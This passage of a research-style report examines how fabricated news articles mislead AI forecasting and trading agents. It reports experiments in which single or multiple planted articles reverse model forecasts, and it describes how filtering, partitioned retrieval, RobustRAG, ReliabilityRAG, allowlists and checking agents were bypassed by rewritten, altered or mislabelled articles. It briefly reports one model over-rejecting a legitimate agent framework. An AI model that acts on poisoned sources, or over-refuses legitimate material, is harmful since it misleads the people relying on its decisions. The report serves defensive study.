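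Finding the copiers depends on knowing which answers are wrong, which in turn depends on discounting the copiers. The method therefore estimates who copies, takes a vote that gives copies less weight, uses the result to estimate the copying again, and repeats until the answers settle. The three researchers tried it on 877 online bookstores that often disagreed about who wrote a book, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple majority vote was right for 71 percent of them. Discounting copies raised this to 83 percent, and also giving more weight to accurate stores raised it to 87 percent.

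They also simulated sources that conspired to replace a true value with a false one, against 25 ordinary sources, only five of which were independent. When the conspirators copied everything from one another, even 1,000 of them failed. But when they copied only half their entries and filled in the rest at random, six were enough. Four were enough when the source they copied from was right about everything except the lie. A patient forger could use this approach to fool an agent by running several sites that publish accurate news until the day of the hoax.

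Copying is also harder to detect in breaking news than in book listings, because a new story offers just one fact to compare. An agent would need a long record of each outlet's past errors, which doesn't exist for a new site. Still, copying is too common to ignore. Metales and colleagues linked 18.9 percent of the news articles they sampled to a near-copy at another outlet.

### How many sources should agree

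A designer can plan for a worst case instead of estimating probabilities. Suppose at most *b* of the agent's sources are bad, either because a forger controls them or because they are wrong. If the agent acts only when *b* + 1 sources agree, the bad sources cannot trigger it without at least one good source.

The agent must also be able to act on real news when all the bad sources stay silent or deny it. The good sources then have to supply all *b* + 1 reports, so the agent needs at least 2*b* + 1 sources. It needs matching reports from two out of three sources to withstand one bad source, and from three out of five to withstand two.

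This assumes that good sources never miss or invent a story. With the earlier illustrative figures, two good outlets both report a real failure only 64 percent of the time, so a two-out-of-three rule would miss 36 percent of real failures when the bad source stayed silent. An agent that watched five outlets and still required two reports would miss fewer than 3 percent. However, if the one bad source pushed a false story, the chance that a good outlet would mistakenly confirm it would rise from about 2 to 4 percent.

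*b* is easy to set too low because it has to cover every outlet that one cause can turn bad at the same time, as in the Vinci case. When Zhao and colleagues grade search agents, they test separately whether an answer draws on at least two sources and whether those sources are independent.

The same arithmetic limits a defense called isolate-then-aggregate, in which the system answers separately from each piece of evidence and then takes the median or majority answer. Suppose seven runs each estimate the probability that the bank has failed. Four read genuine articles and answer 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent, and three read fabricated articles and each answer 95 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 percent. If one of the four genuine articles is replaced with a fabricated one and that run also answers 95 percent, the median jumps to 95 percent. The median stays within the range of the honest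 answers while fabricated articles are a minority, but a forger who supplies the majority can choose it. In tests, Zhang and Stadie found that several false articles could move a median that one could not, and Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found that the defense works only while false articles are a minority.

### When identities are free

All of these counting rules depend on some limit on *b*. There may be no limit on the open web, because a forger who needs one more source can set up another website. If the agent requires ten sources instead of two, the forger has to set up eight more sites, but the agent misses many more true stories.

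Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gave this problem its name. It concerns computer networks that protect themselves by giving the same job to several machines. Such a network can distinguish machines only by the identities they present, so one hostile machine can pose as many. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, this is always possible except under unrealistic conditions. Even if the network made every identity solve a hard puzzle at the same moment, an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest member could still pass as a hundred members.

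Letting members vouch for one another doesn't solve the problem. If the network accepts any newcomer that *q* existing members support, then *q* hostile members can admit as many false identities as they like. A list of trusted news sites that grew by recommendation would have the same weakness.

Douceur also calculated that if a system can tolerate a fraction *φ* of bad identities, and each attacker can present up to *g* of them, the system can tolerate only a fraction *φ*/*g* of bad participants. For example, an agent that can cope with 40 percent of its sources being false can cope with only 4 percent of publishers being dishonest if each dishonest publisher runs ten sites.

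Counting sources therefore makes sense only after someone has limited which sources are eligible. With an allowlist, a forger can't add to the count by registering a new domain, and instead has to get a false story into the listed outlets, as in the Walmart case.

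## Experiments: how agents respond to a fabricated article

The formulas above describe how an agent should weigh a report. To test what agents actually do, researchers add false material to genuine sources and compare the result with a run without it. Between 0 and 97 percent of these attempts succeed, depending on the experiment. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the experiments count as success. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) divides an agent's response to false web content into exposure, adoption, verification, endorsement and recovery. Roughly, these mean finding the false page, starting to use its claim, checking the claim, repeating it to the user and correcting the error later. Success rates tend to be higher in experiments that skip exposure by giving the model the false article directly.

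### Once the model has read the article

Zhang and Stadie tested five recent models from five companies on 183 questions about stock returns and 308 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on sports, politics and economic news. For each question, another model wrote one news story about an invented event that favored a particular answer. The stock stories contained no price figures and no forecasts, so the forecasting model had to work out the direction itself. The researchers also searched the web to check that nobody had reported such an event.

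In the forced version of the test, the model read five passages before forecasting, with the false story first and four genuine passages after it. The main measure was the reversal rate, the share of forecasts opposing a false article that switched to its side once the model had read it. The rate was 82 percent on the stock questions and 74 percent on the prediction-market questions. Some forecasts also switch by chance. When the researchers repeated the forecasts without the false article, 17 percent of the opposing stock forecasts and 5 percent of the opposing prediction-market forecasts reversed.

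The fabricated article swayed every model, with rates on stocks ranging from 75 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 97 percent for Grok 4.20. The subject mattered more on the prediction markets, where models reversed 88 percent of opposing forecasts on politics but only 51 percent on sports.

Any new article might change a forecast, so Zhang and Stadie also put a genuine one in the same position. It changed the decision (up, down or too small to act on) in 22 percent of stock forecasts, compared with 64 percent for the false article. On the prediction markets, the figures were 17 and 52 percent. However, the false article addressed the exact question, while the genuine one was just another story from the same two weeks. A true report of equally dramatic news might have moved the forecasts just as far.

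Lu and Zhang found a similar effect in much smaller models. They used 500 questions with known outcomes, an archive of 17.4 million news articles and three forecasting systems built on models that anyone can download. These systems had to find the false article through their own searches. In one system, a single false article still flipped 56 percent of the forecasts that disagreed with it, compared with 12 percent that flipped between two runs without it. That 12 percent may be too low a baseline, because five balanced articles on the same topic pushed 30 percent of forecasts from no to yes. The systems were also poor forecasters. The outcome was yes for 15 percent of the questions, and answering "15 percent" every time would have scored better than any of the systems.

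### Doubt and contradiction

Zhang and Stadie separately tested whether models can recognize an invented story. They showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98 percent of the false articles, but also 46 percent of the genuine passages. When told that exactly one of five passages was false, the models picked the right one 94 percent of the time. The false articles did stand out in some way, but an agent reading the news isn't told how many of the articles are false.

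While forecasting, the models rarely mentioned that the event might be false. In systems that searched once, 95 percent of the written explanations gave the invented event as a reason for the forecast, and 6 percent expressed doubt that it was real. The prompt may be partly responsible, because although it warned that the evidence might be unreliable, it also told the model to "never refuse a numeric answer." A model allowed to answer "unconfirmed" might have done better.

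Contradictory articles didn't make the models cautious either. In one run, a model expected Texas Instruments shares to rise 0.6 percent over five days. The researchers then gave it two invented stories, one about a huge supply contract and one about an antitrust lawsuit. The model forecast a 4 percent gain when it read the contract story first and a 6.5 percent loss when it read the lawsuit story first. Of the 614 explanations that models wrote after reading two opposing fabrications, 83 percent mentioned the conflict, but none hedged on the direction. An agent that finds both a false report and its denial could fail in the same way, although the researchers didn't test denials.

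The publisher's name had almost no effect on the forecasts of Lu and Zhang's small models. The same five articles raised the forecast probability by 0.215 when attributed to major news agencies and by 0.212 when attributed to obscure websites. An agent's designer therefore can't rely on such a model to discount an article from an unknown site.

In these experiments, the archive usually contained nothing that refuted the invented event. In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) gave agents plenty of contrary evidence. They generated four fictional worlds with thousands of articles on news sites, blogs and research pages, and asked 587 questions about them, each ten times. They discarded questions that a strong model could answer without searching. In the false condition, the top result of the first search was an article with a wrong answer. The truthful articles remained searchable, and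 agents could keep searching for up to 100 rounds.

With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, o3's from 48.4 to 16.7 percent and GPT-4o's from 27.2 to 3.8 percent. The agents hardly searched more, with GPT-5's average rising from 6.45 to 6.61 tool calls (searches and page reads) per question. The average gap between GPT-5's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 30 to 64 percentage points. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 82 percent, compared with 18 percent accuracy.

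One question asked for the maximum penalty under a fictional law. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million, and the fabricated one gave $8.7 million. GPT-4o searched once, read the fabricated article and answered $8.7 million with 90 percent confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the false figure. An agent therefore has to compare the claims in the pages it opens, not just open more of them.

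People did far better than the agents, scoring 98 percent without the false article and 93 percent with it, though on only 50 questions from one world. The instructions warned people that articles might be false, but the agents' prompt also told them to be skeptical and to cross-reference. The models' age is a bigger limitation, since the newest of the six, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. All six came from OpenAI, and two of them, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly even without the false article.

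### Whether the search finds the article

In the second version of their test, Zhang and Stadie added the false article to the news archive and let each system search as it normally would. Systems that used simple searches often missed it. Four of the five search methods they tried on stock questions found it in 2 to 4 percent of runs. The fifth, which combined keyword matching with matching by meaning, found it in 15 percent.

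Genuine news can keep a false article out of an agent's search results. On prediction-market questions about whether a price would be above a certain level on a certain date, the false article reversed 88 percent of opposing forecasts when the model had to read it. But the search found the article only 5 percent of the time, because many genuine price reports ranked higher.

The researchers also rebuilt two forecasting systems that companies run in production. In the AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, ten agents each make up to six searches, and a supervising model reviews their forecasts. xAI's system averages eight separate forecasts by its Grok model. On 60 stock questions, at least one agent in the Bridgewater system found the false article 88 percent of the time, and at least one run in the xAI system found it 90 percent of the time. A single search found it 17 percent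 of the time. Ten agents that word their searches differently are much more likely to find a given article than one agent is.

Wider searching also makes the article a smaller share of what an agent reads. An agent in these systems read about 22 passages instead of five. In the forced test, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54 percent of opposing stock forecasts, compared with 80 percent for the simple systems using the same models. The benefit depended on the model. With Grok 4.20, both rebuilt systems reversed more than 90 percent.

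When the systems did their own searching, the AIA Forecaster and the best simple system both reversed 33 percent of opposing stock forecasts. The simple system rarely found the article, so most of its reversals were chance variation, while the article caused most of the AIA Forecaster's. The rebuilt systems did worse on politics, where the AIA Forecaster reversed 63 percent and the xAI system 74 percent. In one example, the xAI system changed its forecast for Disney shares from a 1.4 percent gain to a 2.4 percent loss after its search found an invented story about a $2.5 billion fine.

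In 29 percent of the forced runs, the AIA Forecaster's supervisor wrote that the event rested on a single wire report or was missing from other coverage. But its forecast replaces the agents' average only when the supervisor is highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor overrode the average in 15 of 180 runs. Eleven of those changes moved the forecast toward the false article, which the supervisor's own searches had also found.

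The 90 percent figure may be too high for the live web. Zhang and Stadie followed the companies' published descriptions of their systems but replaced the web with archives of 3,000 to 4,500 passages, where a false article competes with few others. They didn't test the real systems because that would have meant publishing fake financial news. But Lu and Zhang's archive was thousands of times larger, and their search still found the false articles 84 percent of the time. Their systems also graded each article's relevance from 1 to 6 before using it. The false articles averaged 5.8 and the genuine ones 3.4, presumably because real reporters don't write with a particular forecasting question in mind.

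### Why average accuracy hides the harm

In Zhang and Stadie's forced test, false articles did not make the models' forecasts worse. The models predicted the direction of a stock correctly 48 percent of the time without the articles and 52 percent with them, a difference within the range of chance. A company that relies on a drop in accuracy to detect an attack might therefore miss it.

The harm shows up when the questions are split by whether the false article happened to point the right way. Although the event was invented, the article matched the stock's actual direction on 96 questions and got it wrong on 87. Accuracy fell from 50 to 15 percent when the article was wrong and rose from 46 to 86 percent when it was right. These changes roughly cancel out because the model follows the article either way, and a forger who can't see the future is right about half the time. Average accuracy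 would therefore stay about the same even if someone else were choosing most of the company's trades.

The effect was weaker for more distant forecasts. On a separate set of questions about 37 stocks, the reversal rate fell between the 7-day and 30-day forecasts from 72 to 54 percent for the simple systems, from 53 to 38 percent for the AIA Forecaster, and from 95 to 39 percent for the xAI system. Zhang and Stadie did not test why. One plausible reason is that a month leaves time for other news to move the stock, which makes any one event less important. Agents that react to breaking news usually act at the short end of that range, where the effect was stronger.

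### Agents that resisted

Other experiments found much lower rates, at least for some models. Dong and colleagues added one unreliable page to five real search results and tested 17 models, most of them from 2025. In the misinformation tests, GPT-4.1-mini gave the intended false answer 96.7 percent of the time when given results from one fixed search, and 90.6 percent when it could run its own searches. For GPT-5, the figures were 35.6 and 8.3 percent. These rates probably overstate the danger of an average bad page, because the researchers kept only test cases that had already misled a small model.

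More searching helped GPT-5 here but greatly increased exposure to the false article in the rebuilt forecasting systems. Much of this difference comes from how the experiments were designed. Dong and colleagues added the false page only to the first search, so every later search returned genuine pages, whereas any search of Zhang and Stadie's archive could return the false article.

GPT-5 resisted the false article well in this test but did very badly in the Synthetic Web, and that difference is harder to explain. Position may be one reason, since Shah and Ozgur put the false article first in the list, while Dong and colleagues put theirs last. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, the forecast moved by 0.26 when a false article ranked first and by 0.08 when the highest-ranked one was seventh or lower. GPT-5 also knew nothing about the Synthetic Web's fictional worlds, and Shah and Ozgur counted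 every wrong answer, whether or not it came from the false article.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models on requests for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology. In the test, SearchGEO, false pages promoted a particular product or service, and the attack succeeded if the agent recommended it. The success rate ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and averaged 13.4 percent. The average includes methods that almost never worked, such as hiding text in a page. A single page posing as an authority succeeded 14.2 percent of the time, and several pages that supported one another succeeded more often.

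These results are encouraging but hard to apply to news. A model asked to recommend a product has usually learned about established brands in training and can find alternatives in the genuine search results. An agent reading that a bank failed ten minutes ago has no knowledge of the event from training and no other reports to compare.

A model can also resist false material because it rejects too much. In a smaller test about installing add-ons for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases even with no false material present. By contrast, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases, although GPT-5.4-mini had recommended the promoted product in only 0.8 percent of the main tests.

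In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing an agent that trades. Their simulated agent chose each day whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin, using prices and news from 60 days in 2023. False items made up 69 percent of the news it retrieved, but 26.67 percent of its decisions differed from those in a run without false news. Another method of generating false news raised the false share to 73 percent but changed 15 percent of decisions.

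Most of these items were real news with small alterations, which may affect a model less than an invented disaster would. The agent also saw unaltered price data. The 26.67 percent figure partly reflects changes the researchers made to the agent's own instructions, for example to make it overconfident. Without those changes, the figure was 23.33 percent. Some of the remaining effect may be chance, since Zhang and Stadie found that repeating a clean run changed 18 percent of decisions in a system that searched once.

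| Study | False material | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Stadie, forced | One of five passages | An opposing forecast switches sides | 74% (prediction markets), 82% (stocks) |
| Lu and Zhang | One article in a large archive | An opposing forecast crosses 50% | 56% |
| Shah and Ozgur, GPT-5 | Top result of the first search | Any wrong answer | 82%, against 35% without it |
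| Dong and colleagues, misinformation | One page added to five real results | The answer contains the planned error | 8% to 97% |
| Chen and colleagues | One to three of ten results | The agent recommends the promoted product | 0% to 31% |
| Liu and colleagues | Altered news every day | The trade differs from the clean run | 27% |

### From a changed forecast to an action

None of these agents moved real money. A forecast can switch from slightly up to slightly down without giving anyone a reason to trade. Zhang and Stadie allowed for this by setting the smallest move that a user would act on, such as half a percentage point for a one-day forecast. On one set of 41 stock questions, 68 percent of forecasts made without the false article fell below that minimum, compared with 30 percent when the model saw a single false article. The article therefore often made a forecast large enough to trade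 on when it otherwise would not have been.

Whether an agent then acts depends on its rules. Lu and Zhang found that one false article raised the forecast probability by an average of 13 percentage points. If an article did the same to the cash agent's estimate that its bank has failed, raising it from nearly zero to about 13 percent, the agent would move the money under the earlier 2.4 percent threshold but not under the 50 percent one.

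Even when an agent makes real trades, its owner may not notice the damage for some time. Liu and colleagues' agent earned 23.5 percent over the 60 days with clean news and 22.3 percent under their attack. Under three other attacks, which also changed its decisions, it earned between 40 and 53 percent. Those gains were luck, and an owner who looked only at the returns would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

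## Experiments: filters, source lists and separated retrieval under attack

Researchers have also run these attacks against systems with defenses. Most of the defenses stopped a single false article, but a modest change to the attack got past each of them. Several defenses also changed forecasts or discarded true news on days without an attack.

Some forecasts reverse by chance, even when the model has read no false article. The rate at which this happens, called the noise floor, is the lowest reversal rate a defense can achieve. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments on stock questions, it was between 9 and 20 percent, depending on the system.

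### Asking a model to remove fabrications

In passage filtering, a model judges each retrieved text and drops those it thinks are fabricated. In Zhang and Stadie's version, the forecasting model judges each of five retrieved passages separately, given the current date, and then makes its forecast from those that remain. In 5 percent of runs, no passages remained and the model forecast from the question alone. Microsoft and NVIDIA offer similar filters, but these screen for hidden instructions, sensitive data and irrelevant text, not false news.

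The filter removed 99.7 percent of the invented articles. On 100 stock questions, with the false article given to the model, the reversal rate fell from 74 to 23 percent, close to the noise floor. On a second set of questions, it fell from 67 to 17 percent. False articles that pointed the wrong way had cut accuracy on the second set by 25 percentage points, and the filter eliminated this loss.

However, the filter also removed 34 percent of the genuine passages and 47 percent of the genuine articles that were new to the system. If the cash agent's bank really failed, a filter like this might delete the first report about half the time. Such a filter has little information to use besides how the text reads.

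With no attack under way, filtering changed 27 percent of the system's decisions. Running the unfiltered system again changed 18 percent, so the filter accounts for about 9 percentage points. Filtering also made the system less likely to act. Only 37 percent of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on were still large enough and pointed the same way after filtering. Accuracy did not fall measurably, but it had little room to fall because these models predicted the direction of a stock correctly only about half the time.

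The filter did much worse against real articles in which the researchers had changed one fact. It removed only 35 percent of them, and they reversed 32 percent of opposing forecasts with or without the filter. The filter still reduces the share of forecasts an attacker can reverse from 74 percent to 32, because it leaves the attacker with altered articles, which are less persuasive than invented disasters.

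Lu and Zhang also tested a filter that needs less computation than having a model judge each article. It measures how predictable a text is, because text written by a language model tends to be more predictable than text written by a person. With the threshold set to discard 5 percent of genuine news, it caught every false article. When Lu and Zhang changed one setting of the program that wrote the articles, the filter caught only 31 percent. The articles that got through reversed 67 percent of the opposing forecasts. A hoax written by a person, as the Vinci release presumably was, might not look machine-written.

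Filtering articles for relevance can make a system more vulnerable to false ones. When Lu and Zhang made one of their systems keep fewer and more relevant articles, its forecasts improved in normal use, but its reversal rate under attack by five false articles rose from 74 to 77 percent. The false articles addressed the question directly, so the stricter filter mostly removed genuine ones, and the false share of what the model read rose from about 40 percent to almost 80 percent. One of Zhang and Stadie's systems graded passages and could drop those it judged incorrect, but its reversal rate was 84 percent, about the same as for systems with no grading.

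### Splitting the archive

A different approach, partitioned retrieval, limits how many forecasts a false article can affect. Each run of the system searches a separate part of the archive. Zhang and Stadie used eight parts and eight runs, assigned every passage to a part by a fixed rule, and took the median of the eight forecasts. A single false passage sits in one part, so it can distort only one forecast, which is not enough to move the median far.

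The reversal rate fell from 82 percent when all eight runs read the false article to 14 percent when only one did. This comparison overstates the benefit of partitioning, because an ordinary search would rarely deliver the article to all eight runs. When the systems ran their own searches, one false article reversed 20 percent of opposing forecasts without partitioning and 15 percent with it, a difference well within the margin of error.

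Partitioning failed when the researchers added four differently written articles about the same invented event. The articles ended up in different parts, and the share of runs that retrieved one rose from 14 to 36 percent. The reversal rate rose to 38 percent, compared with 33 percent on the same questions without partitioning. The misled runs were sometimes the majority, so they determined the median. These figures come from only about 30 questions, but a second set showed a similar rise.

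With no attack, partitioning changed 21 percent of decisions, compared with 9 percent for a repeat run. It also cut the system's response to a genuine new article by about a third. This is hard to avoid because a true exclusive also sits in only one part of the archive, so the other seven runs outvote the one that found it.

### Filtering and partitioning together

The two defenses have different weaknesses, so Zhang and Stadie combined them by having each of the eight runs filter its own passages before forecasting. The table shows reversal rates when the systems did their own searching. The noise floor for these systems was 9 percent.

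| False articles in the archive | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented article | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented articles, written differently | 38% | 11% |
| 1 altered real article | 12% | 6% |
| 4 versions of an altered real article | 17% | 7% |
| 8 versions | 18% | 14% |
| 16 versions | 26% | 18% |

The filter removed nearly all invented articles, so writing more of them no longer helped the attacker. A single altered article often passed the filter but reached too few runs. The attacker therefore needed many versions of an altered article. With sixteen versions, 38 percent of runs still included at least one after filtering.

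The test of sixteen versions covered only 42 questions, so it is less certain than the table suggests that sixteen versions defeat the combination. The reversal rate rose by 11 points between four and sixteen versions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 20. That rise met the standard for failure the researchers had set in advance, but the gap between 18 percent and the 9 percent floor could still be due to chance. The evidence is a little stronger for decisions, 17 percent of which changed under attack, compared with 9 percent in a repeat run. The researchers did not test more than sixteen versions.

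Even on days without an attack, the combination changed 29 percent of decisions. It discarded 39 percent of the genuine passages, and the share of forecasts large enough to act on fell from 38 to 24 percent. Each forecast took 48 calls to a language model, 40 to judge passages and eight to forecast, while a simple system needs one. A treasurer who checks on one bank each morning could easily make that many calls, but a trading firm that follows thousands of stocks might not be able to.

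Most agents that search the open web can't combine the filter with separated retrieval, because every document has to be assigned to exactly one part of the archive before the search starts. A company can do this with its own archive, but a web-searching agent queries an index that another company runs and gets back the top results from the whole index. Ten such agents can all receive the same false page. The two forecasting systems that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt work this way in production, so they can use only the filter.

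### Separating the search results

An agent that can't divide the index can still split up the search results. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this isolate-then-aggregate approach with a defense called RobustRAG. It generates a separate answer from each search result or small group of results, then combines them so that each has only limited influence on the final answer.

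For multiple-choice questions, the system can take a vote. Suppose a search returns ten passages and an attacker controls one. If six of the nine genuine passages lead to one answer and three to another, the leading answer is ahead by three votes, so the attacker's one vote can't change the result, whatever the false passage contains. For free-text answers, one version of RobustRAG collects the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

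This design lets the researchers certify some questions, which means proving mathematically that the system will answer them correctly no matter what an attacker writes in a given number of passages. With one false passage out of ten, Xiang and colleagues certified 38 percent of 100 short-answer questions about recent news for one small model. Without an attack, the model answered 71 percent of the same questions correctly with the defense and 69 percent without it. Actual attacks did less damage than the certificate allows for, and those of their success rates that had exceeded 90 percent fell to around 10 percent with the defense. The defense made answers 1.2 to 3.7 times slower.

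The guarantee depends on useful genuine passages outnumbering false ones. When five of ten passages were false, the certified share fell to zero. Computing a certificate also requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be genuine, so researchers can use it to evaluate a system in the laboratory, but an agent can't use it to decide whether to trust breaking news.

For breaking news, the assumption about useful passages is the bigger problem. When a passage doesn't address the question, the model answers "I don't know," and RobustRAG doesn't count that answer. In the short-answer tests, RobustRAG kept a keyword if it appeared in at least three of the remaining answers or in a fifth of them, whichever was fewer. Suppose the cash agent asks whether its bank failed this morning and finds one false report and nine older articles about the bank's earnings and branches. If the model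 answers "I don't know" for all nine articles, only the answer from the false report remains, and RobustRAG keeps its keywords.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) checks for contradictions instead of counting keywords. A model again answers from each search result separately, and a second, smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest group of results whose answers don't contradict one another and writes its final answer from those. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked results.

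With a perfect contradiction checker, the method works whenever fewer than half of the results are false. If the checker makes errors, but their rates stay below certain limits and at most a fifth of the results are false, the chance of keeping any false result shrinks exponentially as the number of results grows. This guarantee holds only for a large enough number of results, so tests are more informative about a typical search that returns ten.

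In one such test, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered questions about recent news. Without an attack, its accuracy was 76 percent with the defense and 77 percent without it. With one malicious page at the top of the results, accuracy was 70 percent with the defense and 49 percent without it. The malicious pages contained instructions to the model rather than false news, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for pages with false statements. For ten results, the defense added less than half a second per question.

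The researchers designed the method to give more weight to high-ranked results because search engines have spent decades making top positions hard to manipulate. The method is therefore weaker when an attacker does reach the top. A version for 50 results, which samples the higher-ranked ones more often, kept a malicious page in its final selection for 61 percent of questions when the page ranked first, 12 percent when it ranked 25th, and less than 1 percent when it ranked last. A false report of a sudden event has few competitors, so it may reach the top more easily than a page promoting a car.

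Looking for a consistent majority can also suppress true news. If the cash agent's bank fails at 9:00, the first report may contradict nine older pages that describe the bank as sound, and the system would discard the correct report. These tests found only small downsides, but they barely measure this problem, because other pages had usually reported the news by the time the researchers ran their searches. An agent could limit the search to the past hour, but then it would have far fewer results to compare.

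Lu and Zhang tested isolate-then-aggregate on forecasting. Their system made one forecast from each article and one from no article, then took the median. One false article reversed 18 percent of opposing forecasts, compared with a noise floor of 12 to 13 percent. Five false articles reversed 52 percent, because they supplied most of the roughly seven forecasts behind each median. Without an attack, the defense improved the forecasts. The small models in this experiment tended to predict "yes" more often when they read more articles at once. Reading the articles separately removed that bias, so better forecasters might not benefit.

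Newer work still assumes that false texts are a minority. The standard test in *PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieves eight texts and makes 20 percent of them false, rounded down to one text.

### Source lists and forged labels

An allowlist avoids the counting problem if it keeps the false articles out. Lu and Zhang's archive contained articles from about 10,600 publishers, and their allowlist admitted the 2,000 that appeared most often. Without the list, five false articles reversed 74 percent of opposing forecasts. With the list, the rate was 14 percent, about the noise floor, when the researchers attributed the articles to obscure websites. It rose to 77 percent when they attributed the same articles to publishers on the list.

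This result is a strong argument against trusting publisher labels. The list worked as designed both times, admitting articles labeled with approved names and rejecting the others. But the label was a text field that the experiment let the attacker fill in. An agent has better protection if it checks the list against the web address its search engine actually visited, because an attacker who labels an article "Reuters" normally can't publish it on Reuters' website. Agents that read aggregated feeds may receive only the label. Lu and Zhang conclude that a source list needs proof of origin that nobody can forge, such as signed feeds or verified domains.

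The source list also has to be applied outside the model, where ordinary software can drop an unlisted article before the model sees it. These small models gave almost the same weight to a major news agency as to an unknown blog, so telling them which sources to prefer would probably have achieved little.

Lu and Zhang found that the list did not measurably reduce forecast accuracy when there was no attack, but this is weak evidence that lists do little harm. The forecasts were already poor, so losing some articles could hardly make them worse. Prediction-market questions also tend to concern events that large publishers cover. The experiment didn't measure what happens when a small local newspaper is the first to report a real event. It also didn't test whether the 2,000 publishers were trustworthy, since the researchers chose them by how often they appeared.

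### Telling the agent to check

All these defenses work on whatever the search returns, but an agent can also search for evidence about a particular claim. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested two ways of making agents do this. They used DeerFlow, an open-source system that searches the web in several rounds and writes a long report, on 100 research tasks. For each task they added up to three documents that supported the same false conclusion, formatted as research papers from prestigious-sounding institutions. The documents raised the share of reports endorsing the false conclusion from zero to between 60 and 76 percent, depending on the language model.

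For the first defense, the researchers added a verification prompt to the user's question. It told the agents to treat everything they retrieved as unverified, and to base their conclusions only on primary sources or on independent sources that did not seem to repeat the same claim. The agents had to qualify or leave out anything with weaker support. With this prompt, they adopted the false conclusion in 37 to 57 percent of reports.

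The second defense was another agent that checked the finished report. It picked out the important claims, searched for evidence on each, corrected those the evidence contradicted, and qualified or removed those it couldn't support. This lowered the range to 20 to 58 percent.

With both defenses, the rate ranged from 15 to 62 percent, and the combination worked best for two of the three models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 57 percent with the prompt, 58 percent with the second agent and 62 percent with both. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the second agent found the false documents again and accepted them as confirmation, because it ran on the same model as the first and searched the same collection. The treasurer's phone call to the deposit insurer doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't rely on web pages that the forger could have written.

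Checking therefore helps, but how much depends heavily on the model. It would probably help less with breaking news, because a search may find nothing to confirm or refute a report that a bank failed ten minutes ago. The experiment used only documents that five models with search access had all judged false beforehand. One of the false conclusions was that a chemistry program had a certain feature, and a search of the program's documentation could show that it didn't.

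Across six combinations of system and model without any defense, the agents adopted the false conclusion in 44 percent of cases when the document was formatted as news and 61 percent when it was formatted as a research paper.

The agent adopted the conclusion in 41 percent of reports when the false documents appeared in its first search, and in 86 percent when they appeared just before it wrote the report. An agent that checks its sources only at the start is therefore vulnerable to a story that breaks while it is working.

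Telling a model to be skeptical protects it less than making it search. The Lu and Zhang system with the stricter relevance filter was also told to treat single-source reports skeptically and to move far from its starting estimate only for concrete, confirmed developments. Its reversal rate was still 77 percent. The five false articles described concrete developments that seemed to confirm one another, so the instructions did not exclude them.

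The drawbacks of checking are largely unknown. Zhu and colleagues scored the defenses by how many false conclusions were stopped, so the scores don't show how many true statements the second agent weakened or deleted. A verification prompt that requires a primary source or two independent sources could easily make an agent ignore a correct first report.

### Defenses that remain untested

None of these experiments tested a source list that verifies who published each article. Zhang and Stadie note that a plausible list would probably include the paid press-release wires their imagined attacker uses. The Walmart hoax was published through such a wire, so anyone verifying publishers' identities would also need to decide which verified publishers to trust.

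They also propose isolation by source for agents that search the web. An operator might assign each website to one agent and have the others ignore its pages. A false story on one site would then reach only one agent, however many versions the site carried. But with eight agents, each would have to discard most of its search results, and a forger with several websites could still reach several agents. Treating near-identical articles as one source would help only against copies that software can recognize.

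Of the untested ideas, a rule that discounts any event resting on a single source would take the least computation. Zhang and Stadie expect it to need no extra model calls. The rule could act on the doubts that the supervising model in the rebuilt Bridgewater system recorded in 29 percent of runs, but it would miss the other 71 percent unless the supervisor checked for sourcing problems in every run. It would also hold back true news that comes from one source, such as Trump's announcement of the tariff pause, and nobody has measured how often that would happen.

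## Measurements: when many reports come from one source

A rule that discounts single-source events requires a count of each event's sources, and the number of articles is a poor estimate of that count. Metales and colleagues sampled 200,000 English articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019, and linked 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy at a different outlet.

### How common copies are

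Their detector compares wording by splitting the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping five-word sequences, then dividing the number of sequences two articles share by the number that appear in either. If each article has 100 sequences and 75 are in both, the score is 75/125, or 0.6, which is the threshold for a link. Checking every pair in the sample would take 20 billion comparisons, so the detector estimates the scores from short numerical fingerprints. It then joins linked articles into groups called chains. Most of the 12,243 chains covered only two outlets, but 165 covered more than ten. An agent that waited for ten outlets to agree could therefore act on ten versions of the same story.

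The true rate of copying is probably higher. The sample held only about 28 percent of its source archive, so the matching copies of many articles were missing. The detector also finds only copies with similar wording. In a separate test, it linked 92 percent of reprints that the researchers had edited as a local paper might, by removing the agency credit and the first line and cutting the last 30 percent. It linked none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. The sampled articles date from before newsrooms could easily reword a story with a chatbot, so the detector might miss more copies today.

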